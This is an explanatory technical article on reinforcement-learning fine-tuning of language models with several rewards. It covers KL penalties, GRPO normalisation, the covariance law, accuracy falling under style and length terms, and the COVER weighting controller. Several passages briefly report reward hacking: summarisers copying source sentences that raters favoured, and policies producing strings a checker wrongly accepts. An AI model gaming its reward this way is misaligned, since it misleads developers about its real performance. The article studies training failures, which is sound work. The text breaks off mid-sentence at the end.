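# Reward interference in language model fine-tuning: how style, length and KL terms can reduce accuracy, exploration and answer depth

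## How a language model is trained on several rewards at once

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning comes late in the training of a large language model, after developers have trained it to predict text from a very large corpus and usually to imitate example answers. The model writes its own answers to a set of prompts, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

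Developers often train a model mainly to give correct answers, but seldom for correctness alone. They also want answers that are short, polite and easy for software to parse, and they may want the model to stay close to an earlier version of itself. So they add other rewards and penalties, called auxiliary terms, to the reward for correctness and train the model on the total. Training can then raise the total while the share of correct answers falls.

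### Sampling, scoring and updating

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and so to each possible answer. The model is called a policy, written π, and π(y|x) is the probability that it gives answer y to prompt x. One training step draws some prompts, samples answers to them from the policy, scores the answers and updates the model's parameters. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, write the update for a broad family of methods as a coefficient multiplied by the gradient of the answer's log-probability. Moving the parameters in the direction of this gradient makes the answer more likely, so a positive coefficient raises the answer's probability and a negative one lowers it.

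In the simplest case, that one coefficient has to combine everything the developer cares about. If a correct but rambling answer and a wrong but brief one get the same coefficient, the update reinforces both equally.

The reward can come from human judgement. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked people to pick the best of four continuations of a text, fitted a second network (the reward model) to those choices, and then trained the language model to get high scores from it. Two of their tasks rewarded only style, one for cheerful text and the other for vividly descriptive text. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) scaled up the method to make InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked four to nine model answers per prompt. The difference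 between two reward-model scores is the predicted log-odds that a person prefers one answer to the other, so a one-point gap means the higher-scoring answer is predicted to be preferred about 73% of the time.

For mathematics and code, a program can check correctness directly by comparing the final answer with the known one or running the code against tests. Developers call the result a verifiable reward. *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek also used verifiable rewards in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), because they had seen learned reward models fail during large-scale training. Training with rewards only for accuracy and format raised the score of their first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. However,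 the model's working was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. An answer checker doesn't measure either problem, which is one reason developers add auxiliary terms even when correctness is easy to verify.

### The combined objective

Most recipes that mix rewards are versions of one formula. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

J(π) = E[ w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) + … ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

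Here r₁ is the main reward, r₂ and the rest are auxiliary rewards or penalties, and the w's are weights the developer sets. E is the average over prompts and sampled answers. The last term is the KL penalty, with coefficient β, and π₀ is the reference policy. Turning several rewards into one number is called scalarization, and a weighted sum is the most common way to do it.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. It is the average of ln π(y|x) − ln π₀(y|x) over answers sampled from the current policy. Suppose the reference policy gives four answers to a question with probability 25% each, and after training the policy gives one of them 97% of the time and the others 1% each. The divergence is then 0.97·ln(0.97/0.25) + 3·0.01·ln(0.01/0.25), or about 1.22. The penalty for this shift is about 0.05 points of reward at β = 0.04, the value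 DeepSeek used in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), and about a thousandth of a point at β = 0.001, the value it used in *DeepSeek-R1*. These coefficients are not comparable across training recipes, because the recipes apply the penalty differently. *DeepSeekMath* averages it over an answer's tokens and keeps it separate from the reward, while Ouyang and colleagues subtract the log-ratio for the whole answer from the reward itself.

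The reference can also be a model other than the starting one. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it is most often the instruction-tuned model but can be an earlier checkpoint from the same run. DeepSeek replaced it with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty limited how fast the policy changed more than how far it moved overall.

Each of these terms has an ordinary justification:

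- Length penalties save computation and keep answers under the token limit, beyond which the software cuts them off.
- Format rewards make the final answer easy to extract and separate it from the working.
- Rewards for tone or readability cover what users notice and a correctness check ignores.
- The KL penalty keeps the text coherent and, as Ziegler and colleagues put it, stops the policy from moving too far from the range where the reward model is valid.

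The last reason is weaker when there is no learned reward model. *DAPO* drops the KL term on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) omits the KL penalty and format rewards to protect exploration.

Combining rewards in a weighted sum is convenient, but it loses information about which rewards a response earned. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy and format rewards, for example, had equal weight. If each is worth 0 or 1, a wrong answer inside the right tags and a correct answer outside them both score 1.

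### From reward to advantage

A raw reward says little on its own. A score of 1 is unremarkable on a question that the model always gets right and valuable on one that it nearly always misses. Training algorithms therefore convert rewards into advantages, which measure how much better or worse an answer did than some baseline. Older methods train a separate network to estimate the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, samples a group of answers to the same prompt and uses the group's own average:

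advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model samples four answers to one question, only the first answer is correct, and correctness is the only reward. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the correct answer an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong answer an advantage of −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The update therefore raises the probability of the first answer and lowers that of the other three. In GRPO's basic form, every token in an answer gets the same advantage, including the tokens of a sound first step in a solution that later fails.

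Some software computes the variance by dividing by three instead of four, which would give +1.5 and −0.5. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate.

When rewards are 0 or 1, as in *Token Hidden Reward* (2025), an answer's normalized reward depends only on whether it is correct and on the share q of correct answers in the group. A correct answer gets √((1−q)/q) and a wrong one −√(q/(1−q)), so a correct answer counts for more when correct answers are rare. With this single reward, if all four answers are correct or all four are wrong, every deviation is zero and the group adds nothing to the update. *DAPO* filters out such groups and samples more prompts until the batch is full. Once auxiliary terms are added to the reward, four correct answers of different lengths no longer have the same total, and dividing by the standard deviation changes how much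 each term counts.

### Spread, exploration and pass@k

Group methods learn from differences between answers, so the variety of the answers matters. Entropy measures that variety. It is the average of −ln π(y|x) over the policy's own answers, and it is high when probability is spread widely and zero when the policy always gives the same answer. In the example with four answers, the policy that spreads probability evenly has an entropy of 1.39, and the policy that gives one answer 97% of the time has an entropy of 0.17.

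Exploration means sampling varied answers during training, including ones that the starting model rarely gives. An answer can earn a reward only if the model samples it. If a good method appears in one of every thousand answers, a group of 16 (the number DeepSeek sampled per question for R1-Zero) has a 1.6% chance of containing it. *DAPO* reports that entropy fell quickly in early runs, until the answers within some groups were nearly identical.

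Mode collapse occurs when a policy concentrates on one or a few answers although others are equally good. Maximizing expected reward does not prevent it, since a policy that always repeats a single top-scoring answer already has the highest possible average. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) credits the KL penalty with avoiding this collapse, because the penalty grows when the policy concentrates on a few answers where the reference policy was spread out.

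Two accuracy measures separate a model's habits from its range. Pass@1 is the chance that one sampled answer is correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is, which for a question with success rate p comes to 1 − (1 − p)^k. Averaged over several questions, the two can move in opposite directions. Here is an invented test with two questions:

| | Success rate, question A | Success rate, question B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@8 |
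|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 20% | 35% | 91% |
| After training | 95% | 1% | 48% | 54% |

Training gives better results to a user who reads one answer, but much worse results to someone who can sample eight answers and check them, for example by running tests on code. It also makes any later round of training that depends on a correct answer to question B much less effective.

*DeepSeekMath* compares a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model before and after GRPO. Training raised the accuracy of a majority vote among k answers but did not raise pass@k. DeepSeek's researchers took this to mean that training had mostly promoted correct answers the model could already produce. This 2024 result covers only one small model, and because a KL penalty was applied throughout, it doesn't show what the penalty contributed.

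### Interference, chosen trade-offs and reward hacking

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, give the name cross-objective interference to the failure in which training on a scalarized score improves some objectives while others get worse. In their experiments an objective counts as suffering interference if it falls from its peak by more than a noise floor and by more than 15% of its range while another objective improves. (They trace the direction of each small step to the covariance between an objective's reward and the combined score.)

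One of their comparisons shows how large the effect can be. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, a small open model, on mathematics problems. It finished at 53.5% correct on their test problems when accuracy was the only reward, and at 35.9% when the reward was a weighted sum of accuracy, clarity and conciseness. The second model still ended far above its starting accuracy, so a developer who compared only the first and last checkpoints would have thought the training succeeded. Comparing the final accuracy with the run's own peak, or with a run without the auxiliary terms, reveals the loss.

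The same curves can also result from a deliberate trade-off. DeepSeek's researchers added a language-consistency reward to DeepSeek-R1, equal to the share of words in the target language. They measured a slight loss of performance but kept the reward because people found the text easier to read. Ouyang and colleagues found that their preference training lowered scores on several public language benchmarks, which they called an "alignment tax". They chose instead to mix in updates on the original pretraining text, which greatly reduced the drop with no loss in labeler preference.

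Reward hacking is a different problem, in which the policy earns a high score without showing the behaviour that the score was supposed to measure. This probably happened with Ziegler and colleagues' summarization models, which mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Labelers rated these summaries very highly, perhaps because some of them used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. DeepSeek's team used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final training stage, because it had found that longer exposure could lead to hacking.

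Suppose a developer adds a length penalty, answers shrink by half and accuracy drops from 80% to 76%. This is a trade-off if the developer saw the drop and accepted it to get cheaper answers, and interference if nobody looked past the combined score. Plotting each reward separately would show the drop in either case. The plots would not show a problem if the accuracy reward stayed at 80% only because the policy had found strings that the checker wrongly accepts, so someone also has to read the answers.

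## Why a rising combined score can lower accuracy

Training on a combined score makes answers with above-average scores more frequent. Accuracy rises if those answers are mostly correct, but if they are mostly short, tidy and wrong, it falls even as the combined score improves. Lu and Jiang express this as a formula, the local covariance law, and measure how often accuracy falls in practice. The formula describes the basic failure well but explains their own experiments less well.

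### The covariance law

Take a single prompt. Let p(y) be the probability that the current policy gives answer y, and let s(y) be that answer's combined score. An idealised training step replaces p with the distribution q that maximises

E_q[s] − (1/η) · KL(q ‖ p)

The KL term here measures distance from the policy as it stood one step earlier, not from the fixed reference policy. The step size η controls how far the policy moves. The solution is

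q(y) = p(y) · exp(η·s(y)) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Each answer's probability grows or shrinks by a factor that depends only on its score. An answer with zero probability stays at zero, so the step can only shift probability among answers that the model already gives.

For small η, exp(η·s) is close to 1 + η·s, and the solution becomes

q(y) ≈ p(y) · [1 + η(s(y) − s̄)]

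where s̄ is the average score under the current policy. Now let r be the reward for one objective, such as accuracy. Multiplying q(y) by r(y), summing over all answers and subtracting the old average gives the law:

change in average r ≈ η · Cov(r, s)

The covariance, E[r·s] − E[r]·E[s], is positive when answers that earn more of r also tend to have a higher combined score s. To first order, then, an objective rises or falls with the sign of its covariance with the combined score. Over a whole dataset, the change is the average of the covariances within each prompt, so differences between prompts have no effect. For example, a model may answer easy questions briefly and correctly and hard ones at length and wrongly. Brevity and accuracy then go together across the dataset, but rewarding brevity raises accuracy only if shorter answers to the same question tend to be the correct ones.

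For a weighted sum of three rewards, the covariance splits into pairs:

Cov(r₁, s) = w₁·Var(r₁) + w₂·Cov(r₁, r₂) + w₃·Cov(r₁, r₃)

If r₁ is accuracy, the first term is never negative, because rewarding accuracy does not by itself lower it. The other two terms are negative when correct answers tend to be longer or less tidy than wrong ones, and if their weights are large enough, the sum is negative too. All three terms depend on the policy's current answers, so the sign of the sum can change during training even though the reward weights stay fixed.

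Evolutionary biologists have used the same relation for decades. *The Price equation program* (2018) states that the average value of a trait changes by the covariance between the trait and fitness, provided that individuals keep their trait values. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies this equation to a small simulation with a finite table of prompts and answers, and defines each answer's fitness as the factor by which its probability grows. With this definition, the equation is exact for steps of any size. Lu and Jiang's law is an approximation because it uses the answer's score instead of this growth factor.

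### A question with two answers

Suppose a model gives only two answers to a question. One is long and correct, and scores 1 for accuracy, 0.2 for brevity and 0.2 for clarity. The other is short and wrong, and scores 0 for accuracy, 1 for brevity and 1 for clarity. The equally weighted average is 0.467 for the correct answer and 0.667 for the wrong one.

Lu and Jiang analyse this kind of case algebraically. Each idealised step raises the log-odds of the wrong answer, ln(p/(1 − p)), by η times the gap between the two totals. With η = 1, the log-odds rise by 0.2 per step. If the model starts by giving the wrong answer 10% of the time, the log-odds start at −2.2, and the probability of the wrong answer passes 50% after about 11 steps.

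| Step | Wrong answer | Accuracy | Average combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 90% | 0.487 |
| 5 | 23% | 77% | 0.513 |
| 11 | 50% | 50% | 0.567 |
| 20 | 86% | 14% | 0.638 |
| 30 | 98% | 2% | 0.662 |

The combined score improves at every step.

The pairwise covariances at step 0 show how each term affects accuracy. The variance of accuracy is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and its covariances with brevity and clarity are both −0.072. A third of the sum of these three values is −0.018, so the law predicts a fall in accuracy of 1.8 percentage points in the first step. The exact fall is 1.95 points, and the difference is the error from treating η as small.

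Accuracy needs more weight to reverse the trend. If accuracy has weight w, and brevity and clarity share the rest, the correct answer totals w + 0.2(1 − w) and the wrong one totals 1 − w. The correct answer scores higher when w is above 0.444. That threshold depends on the correct answer's brevity and clarity scores. If it had scored 0.6 on both instead of 0.2, equal weights would have been enough.

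The outcome also depends on which other answers the model can give. Suppose the same model gives the long correct answer 89% of the time and a third answer, which is short, correct and scores 1 on everything, 1% of the time. Accuracy still falls at first, from 90% to about 76% around step 8, because the wrong answer gains on the long correct one. But the short correct answer's probability grows fastest, and by step 20 accuracy is near 99%. A model that never samples such an answer doesn't recover this way, so two models with the same starting accuracy and the same rewards can end up with very different accuracy.

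### How often accuracy falls in practice

Lu and Jiang ran their experiments on six datasets and nine models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They compared nine ways of combining the objectives with their own method, COVER. The simplest, Linear, is a weighted sum with fixed, equal weights. Others change the weights during training, treat some objectives as constraints, or combine the objectives' gradients instead of their rewards.

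Most of the evidence comes from MATH-500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, with three rewards that are each 0 or 1. Accuracy requires a boxed final answer that matches the reference. Clarity requires a non-empty box and some visible structure, such as two numbered items or two words like "first" and "then". Conciseness requires an answer shorter than the running average of all training answers, so the standard tightens as answers shrink. A brief wrong answer with a box and two sequence words therefore earns two points, more than the one point earned by a long, correct, boxed answer in plain prose.

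The main comparison on MATH-500 pairs ten methods with three small models. Of the 30 runs, 19 showed interference, and 18 of those were on Qwen2.5 models. Lu and Jiang set the threshold for interference at a fall of 15% of the objective's range, after seeing that accuracy-only runs lost at most 11% of their range while the three-reward runs they compared with these lost between 23% and 45%. Any run will show some fall from its peak, because the peak is the highest of many noisy test scores. One method, PAMA, counts as interfering on the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model although its accuracy fell by only 0.04 and little else changed.

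The comparison with single-reward training is firmer evidence, because it doesn't depend on a threshold. These are the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base:

| Rewards used in training | Final accuracy | Fall from peak | Final clarity | Final length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.020 | – | 0.030 | 989 |
| Accuracy only | 0.535 | 0.059 | 0.893 | 505 |
| Clarity only | 0.134 | 0.349 | 0.948 | 1,020 |
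| Conciseness only | 0.000 | 0.153 | 0.000 | 2 |
| All three, equal weights | 0.359 | 0.141 | 0.992 | 113 |

Training on accuracy alone produced most of the clarity gain and halved the length. Adding the other two rewards raised clarity by another ten points and cut the length to 113 tokens, but lowered accuracy by 18 points.

The clarity-only run shows that an auxiliary reward can help at one stage of training and hurt at another. With no reward for correctness, the run averaged 0.416 accuracy between steps 20 and 40. The model probably improved because it learned to box its answers, which let it get credit for what it already knew. The checker reads only boxed answers, and the starting model rarely produced them. Accuracy then fell to 0.134 while clarity stayed high.

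Accuracy also fell in three larger models trained with the same three rewards. Qwen2.5-7B-Base dropped from an early peak of 0.67 to 0.51. An instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters went from 0.50 before training to 0.38, and Ministral 8B went from 0.74 to 0.51. In each case, clarity rose to 0.92 or more and answers shrank to about 100 tokens. But Qwen3-8B-Base improved from 0.31 to 0.80 on MATH-500 and from 0.49 to 0.95 on a set of algebra problems, while its answers shortened from about 1,900 tokens to about 650.

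The results on other tasks are mixed. Lu and Jiang found no interference on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, where accuracy rose from 0.08 to 0.90 and ended at 0.85. They also found none on a safety dataset, but harmlessness there started at 0.999 and had almost no room to improve. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, the share of programs that passed their tests fell from 0.565 to 0.424 when passing and conciseness had equal weights.

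The worst collapse came on XSum, a news summarization task. One reward, coverage, measured how much of the reference summary's wording appeared in the output. Another, faithfulness, measured how much of the output's wording appeared in the reference. Summaries shrank to roughly four tokens, which made it easier to avoid words missing from the reference. Faithfulness rose from 0.155 to 0.794, while coverage fell from 0.241 to 0.054. Because faithfulness here measured only word overlap, a high score doesn't show that the summaries were true.

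### Positive covariance and falling accuracy

While accuracy was falling on MATH-500, its covariance with the training signal was almost never negative, although it should have been if the covariance law explained these declines. In the runs on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, the smoothed covariance usually lay between 0.05 and 0.16, and accuracy still dropped well below its peak.

The law does better at tracking the speed of improvement. On GSM8K, the covariance averaged 0.057 while accuracy was climbing and 0.009 after it levelled off. Part of this match is automatic, though, because the covariance includes the variance of accuracy itself, which shrinks when a model answers nearly every question correctly.

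MBPP is the clearest counterexample. Its two rewards are each 0 or 1 and have equal weight, so a program that passes its tests scores at least 0.5 and one that fails scores at most 0.5. The covariance for passing therefore can't be negative, and the idealised step can't lower the pass rate on any prompt, however large η is. The measured covariance averaged 0.008 and was never negative, but the pass rate still fell by 14 points.

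*OrderGrad* (2026), by a different research group, describes a similar case. Its baseline subtracted at most 0.2 for length from a correctness reward of 0 or 1. Every correct answer therefore outscored every wrong one, but the outputs still collapsed.

The exact form of the equation shows that if accuracy falls on a fixed set of prompts, correct answers must have grown more slowly than wrong ones. If the covariance between correctness and the score is still positive, then the score no longer reliably predicts which answers grow. At least three things can cause this.

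The law averages covariances within prompts, so it leaves out how an update for one prompt changes the answers to others. The idealised step treats each prompt separately, but in a real update all prompts share the same parameters. If every sampled program fails on a programming task, the model can learn only from differences in length. An update that favours the shorter failures may also shorten programs on tasks that the model used to solve.

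The form of the update also matters. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) compares two versions of gradient ascent for a policy that chooses among a fixed list of options. The natural gradient, which corrects for how strongly each parameter affects the probabilities, gives the same growth rule as the idealised step. The plain gradient has an extra factor, the option's current probability, so common options move more than rare ones.

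This can reverse the sign of the change in accuracy. Suppose a long correct answer has probability 0.5 and score 0.4, a short correct one has probability 0.1 and score 1.0, and a wrong one has probability 0.4 and score 0.45. The covariance between accuracy and score is +0.012, so accuracy should rise under the law, but it falls under the plain gradient. The long correct answer is common and loses a lot of probability, the short correct one is too rare to make up for the loss, and the wrong answer gains probability even though its score is below average.

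Modern algorithms also clip updates, ignoring a token once its probability has moved too far from its value at sampling time. Lu and Jiang prove that their law still holds if clipping removes a small enough part of the update. They also saw the same pattern across models with GRPO, which clips, and with REINFORCE, an older algorithm they ran without clipping, so clipping is unlikely to be the cause.

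The last possible cause is the gap between training and test problems, since the law describes the training prompts and the accuracy figures come from held-out ones. The shared settings specify 90 passes over the training problems, so a model could have kept improving on those while it got worse on held-out ones. Overfitting alone doesn't explain the difference between runs, because training only on accuracy lost just 0.059 from its peak. But a model pushed towards very short answers might memorise results more readily than one that works them out. Plotting training accuracy next to test accuracy would help separate this cause from the other two.

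A standard test for conflicting objectives also failed to detect the declines. Researchers who train networks on several tasks often treat a negative cosine between two tasks' gradients as a sign of conflict. Lu and Jiang found that these cosines were mostly zero or above on three models and drifted towards zero during training. If no two gradients oppose each other, a small enough step along their weighted sum can't hurt any objective. So neither of these first-order measures can be relied on to detect such declines.

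Lu and Jiang also tried a remedy for gradient starvation, in which a network learns an easy feature and then receives little signal about harder ones. The remedy penalizes large raw outputs from the network. At every penalty strength they tested, the trained policy chose tokens uniformly at random, even with accuracy as the only reward. The penalty sums over a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, and even its weakest version made the gradient about 2,500 times larger. Because the penalty alone made the policy random, the experiment neither supports nor rules out gradient starvation as a cause.

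### Why some models are spared

The covariance law concerns one step at a time and gives no reason why Qwen3 improved on every objective under rewards that made Qwen2.5 worse. Lu and Jiang approach this question through the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, a property that lets an optimizer reach the best value even when the objective is not convex. Writing V for the average combined score and V* for its maximum, the condition is

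½ ‖∇V‖² ≥ μ · (V* − V), with μ > 0

In words, the gradient can be small only when the score is already close to its best. Training then can't stall at a poor solution. Lu and Jiang derive this formula for μ:

μ = (1/2B) · [ p*/(1 − p*) · s* · γ − 2B·σ_max ]

Here p* is the probability that the policy gives the best-scoring answer, s* is that answer's score and B is a bound on all scores. The quantity γ grows with the answer's length L and with how closely its tokens' gradients align. It also depends on σ_min, the smallest stretching factor of the map from parameters to token scores; σ_max is the largest. The idea is that a model learns well if it already gives the best answer fairly often and if the gradients from different tokens reinforce each other. Training with the same rewards could therefore succeed on one model and stall on another.

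The proof assumes that each prompt has a single best answer with a clear margin over the rest, that the gradients from different tokens point in broadly similar directions, and that no token has a probability above 1 − ε unless the policy is already optimal.

The last assumption undermines the result. If each of L tokens has a probability of at most 1 − ε, the whole answer has a probability of at most (1 − ε)^L, so p*/(1 − p*) is at most 1/(Lε). γ is at most about √L · ε · σ_min. Their product is therefore at most about σ_min/√L, so the positive part of the bracket is always smaller than the 2B·σ_max that the formula subtracts. This makes μ negative for every policy short of the optimum. The inequality then holds for any function and guarantees nothing about convergence.

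Even a positive μ would apply only to the combined score, which can converge while accuracy falls, as in the two-answer example. Lu and Jiang treat the theorem mainly as an explanatory framework. They note that its quantities require too much computation for modern models, and that a training method based on an approximation of the theorem brought no improvement.

The remaining conjecture, which is reasonable but unproven, is that the outcome depends on which answers the starting model can already produce. If Qwen3 often finds short correct solutions, as in the three-answer case above, training can make its answers both shorter and more accurate. Its final answers fit this idea because they became shorter but still ran to about 650 tokens, not a hundred.

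*GD²PO* (2026) measured how often rewards conflicted during training and found that the pattern over time varied with the model, the rewards and the task. Accuracy on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base peaked early and then declined, but *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) shows a run on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in which correctness improved substantially only after the length reward had come close to its maximum. Poor accuracy midway through a run can therefore still improve.

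### Raising the weight of a failing objective

COVER is a controller that uses the covariance to adjust the weights during training. After each update it computes, for every objective, the covariance between the reward and the weight that the clipped update gave to each answer. It smooths this number over time and compares it with a target. If the covariance is below the target, COVER raises the objective's weight in proportion to the shortfall. If it is above, the weight stays where it is. (COVER replaces Covariance Targeted Weight Adaptation, or CTWA, the method in the first version of the paper.)

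On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, the benefit depended on setting a target that the covariance never reached:

| Covariance target for accuracy | Final share of weight on accuracy | Final accuracy | Fall from peak | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 (same as Linear) | 33% | 0.358 | 0.149 | 116 |
| 0.15 | 38% | 0.351 | 0.165 | 106 |
| 0.20 | 46% | 0.389 | 0.128 | 118 |
| 0.40 | 74% | 0.435 | 0.101 | 189 |

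With a target of 0.15, which is within the covariance's usual range, COVER did no better than equal weights. With a target of 0.40, accuracy fell by 0.101 instead of 0.149. But at that target the weight on accuracy rose at every step and ended at 74% of the total, so the controller acted as a fixed schedule of increases and hardly responded to the covariance.

A plain weighted sum with most of its weight on accuracy might have done as well. The MATH-500 experiments didn't test one, so they can't show that measuring covariance helps. Final accuracy was also ten points below the 0.535 reached by training on accuracy alone.

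On IFEval, a set of prompts with checkable instructions such as a required word count, COVER satisfied 71.4% of the instructions, while a run that fixed each weight at COVER's average satisfied 67.6%. Lu and Jiang take this as a sign that the timing of the weight changes matters. However, equal weights, the simplest method, reached 69.3%, and the spread between runs was about four points, so COVER's advantage over equal weights is within the noise. The run with COVER's average weights also scored higher than COVER on helpfulness, 0.764 against 0.729.

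COVER works best against a slow decline. On MBPP, it made the pass rate fall by 0.090 instead of 0.141, but conciseness ended at 0.720 instead of 0.864.

COVER failed on XSum, mostly because it was too slow. With the default settings, a covariance of zero raises the first objective's weight by about 0.75% a step, so its share of the total weight rises only from 33% to 35% in ten steps. By then, coverage had fallen by nearly half. The share reached 68% by the end of training, but coverage finished at 0.053, about the same as without COVER, and faithfulness finished lower. Once a model writes only four-token summaries, it produces few better ones for a larger coverage reward to reinforce.

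The target that worked best for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 0.40, was not the best for the larger Qwen2.5-7B-Base. On the larger model, equal weights gave an average final accuracy of 0.299, with very large differences between runs. A target of 0.10 raised the average to 0.449 and made the runs much more consistent. With a target of 0.20, accuracy was 0.483 at step 210 but fell to 0.276 by the end. With a target of 0.40, accuracy at step 210 averaged 0.160 with a spread of 0.277. If there were three runs, those figures would fit two at zero and one near 0.48.

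## How normalising rewards changes their real weight

GRPO divides the total rewards for each group of answers to a question by their standard deviation. How much a reward term counts therefore depends on both its weight and how much it varies among those answers, so halving the weight on a length reward often doesn't halve its effect.

### Weight times spread

Take a total reward of w₁r₁ + w₂r₂, and let σ₁ and σ₂ be the standard deviations of the two rewards within one group of answers. Let z₁ and z₂ be the same rewards after subtracting the group mean and dividing by σ₁ or σ₂. If σ is the standard deviation of the total, GRPO's advantage is

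A = (w₁σ₁/σ) · z₁ + (w₂σ₂/σ) · z₂

Since z₁ and z₂ have the same spread, the two rewards influence the update in the ratio w₁σ₁ to w₂σ₂. The developer sets the weights w₁ and w₂, but the standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ depend on the model's answers and vary between questions.

If a reward is either 0 or 1 and a share q of the answers earn a 1, its standard deviation σ is √(q(1 − q)), which is largest when q is one half. Suppose correctness and format have equal weight, and of 16 answers to a hard question, eight have the right format and one is correct. Then σ is 0.50 for format and 0.24 for correctness, so format counts about twice as much as correctness.

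The imbalance can be much larger when the rewards have different scales. Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems without reference answers. One reward measured how many of seven sampled answers agreed with each other, with a small bonus for format, and the other measured how confident the model was in its own tokens. Both had a weight of 0.5. When the researchers added the rewards and then normalised the total, the confidence reward's gradient was 10 to 20 times as large as the agreement reward's. Accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 69.4% and had dropped to 46.5% by step 280. When they normalised each reward before adding, accuracy peaked at 73.0% and was still 67.2% at step 280. The advantages had the same overall spread in both runs, so larger updates don't explain the gap. Neither reward checks correctness, though, and the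 loss of accuracy might be smaller in training with a reward that does.

### A length penalty whose coefficient cancels

The effect is most extreme when one of the rewards doesn't vary at all. Suppose every answer in a group is correct and the reward is 1 − λL, where L is the answer's length in tokens and λ is the penalty per token. The group's mean reward is 1 − λL̄, where L̄ is the mean length, and its standard deviation is λσ_L, where σ_L is the standard deviation of the lengths. The advantage is then

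A = [(1 − λL) − (1 − λL̄)] / (λσ_L) = (L̄ − L) / σ_L

and λ has dropped out. Here are four correct answers under two penalties, one a hundred times as large as the other:

| Length (tokens) | Reward, λ = 0.001 | Reward, λ = 0.00001 | Advantage in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.80 | 0.998 | +1.34 |
| 300 | 0.70 | 0.997 | +0.45 |
| 400 | 0.60 | 0.996 | −0.45 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.995 | −1.34 |

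When correctness is the only reward, a single wrong answer among four gets an advantage of −1.73. The 500-token answer is correct, but the update penalises it nearly as strongly.

In practice the cancellation is not quite exact, because software adds a small constant ε to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, derive the exact form for an auxiliary term b with mean b̄ and standard deviation s_b:

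A = (b − b̄) / (s_b + ε/λ)

With their ε of one millionth, λ would have to fall to about 10⁻⁸ per token before the advantages in the table halved.

The coefficient does matter in groups that contain both correct and wrong answers, because correctness then contributes to the standard deviation. Suppose the 200-token answer is wrong and the other three are correct. With λ = 0.0001, the advantages are −1.73 for the wrong answer and +0.60, +0.58 and +0.55 for the correct ones. The advantages of the 300-token and 500-token answers differ by 0.05. When all four answers are correct, they differ by 1.79, nearly 40 times as much.

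A length penalty in GRPO is therefore strongest on questions that the model always gets right. A developer might want this, since shorter answers do the least harm on easy questions. But the developer didn't choose this strength and can't reduce it by lowering λ, and the penalty's overall effect grows during training as more groups become entirely correct. λ also cancels in groups where every answer is wrong, if the penalty applies to wrong answers too.

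This problem led Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025) to abandon GRPO in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*. Their reward was 1 + α/√L for a correct answer of L tokens and zero for a wrong one. The formula was meant to be lenient about length on hard questions, since the reward gap between 300 and 600 tokens is almost nine times the gap between 7,000 and 10,000. Dividing by the standard deviation removes that difference whenever all the answers are correct. Ling and colleagues report that under GRPO answers shrank very quickly and the model optimised only for length, but they give no figures.

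They switched to RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other answers in the group without dividing the result. In the four-answer example, RLOO gives advantages of ±200λ and ±67λ, so the coefficient works as intended. It can still be too high. On a 7-billion-parameter model, raising α from 1 to 10 cut the average MATH-500 answer from 2,015 tokens to 816 and accuracy from 91.2% to 78.9%.

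Amplifying a small reward term is not always harmful. Gwak and Ritter trained Qwen3-1.7B on 30 AIME problems, with agreement with the majority answer as the main reward. They added an auxiliary term based on how the model's uncertainty varied over an answer. This term could change the reward by at most 0.05, while the main reward differed by 2 between agreeing and disagreeing answers. When all the answers in a group agreed, they earned the same main reward, so the auxiliary term alone determined the advantage. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 2.08 points higher after training with the term than without it. One of the four benchmarks consisted of the training problems, so part of the gain may not carry over to new questions.

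### Different rewards, same advantage

Normalising the total can also hide differences between answers. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, illustrate this with two answers and two rewards of 0 or 1. Each answer totals 0, 1 or 2. If the totals are 0 and 1, GRPO assigns −0.71 and +0.71. It assigns the same advantages if the totals are 0 and 2, although the better answer has now earned both rewards. (These values use the variance convention that divides by one instead of two.)

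Their remedy, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), changes the order of the steps:

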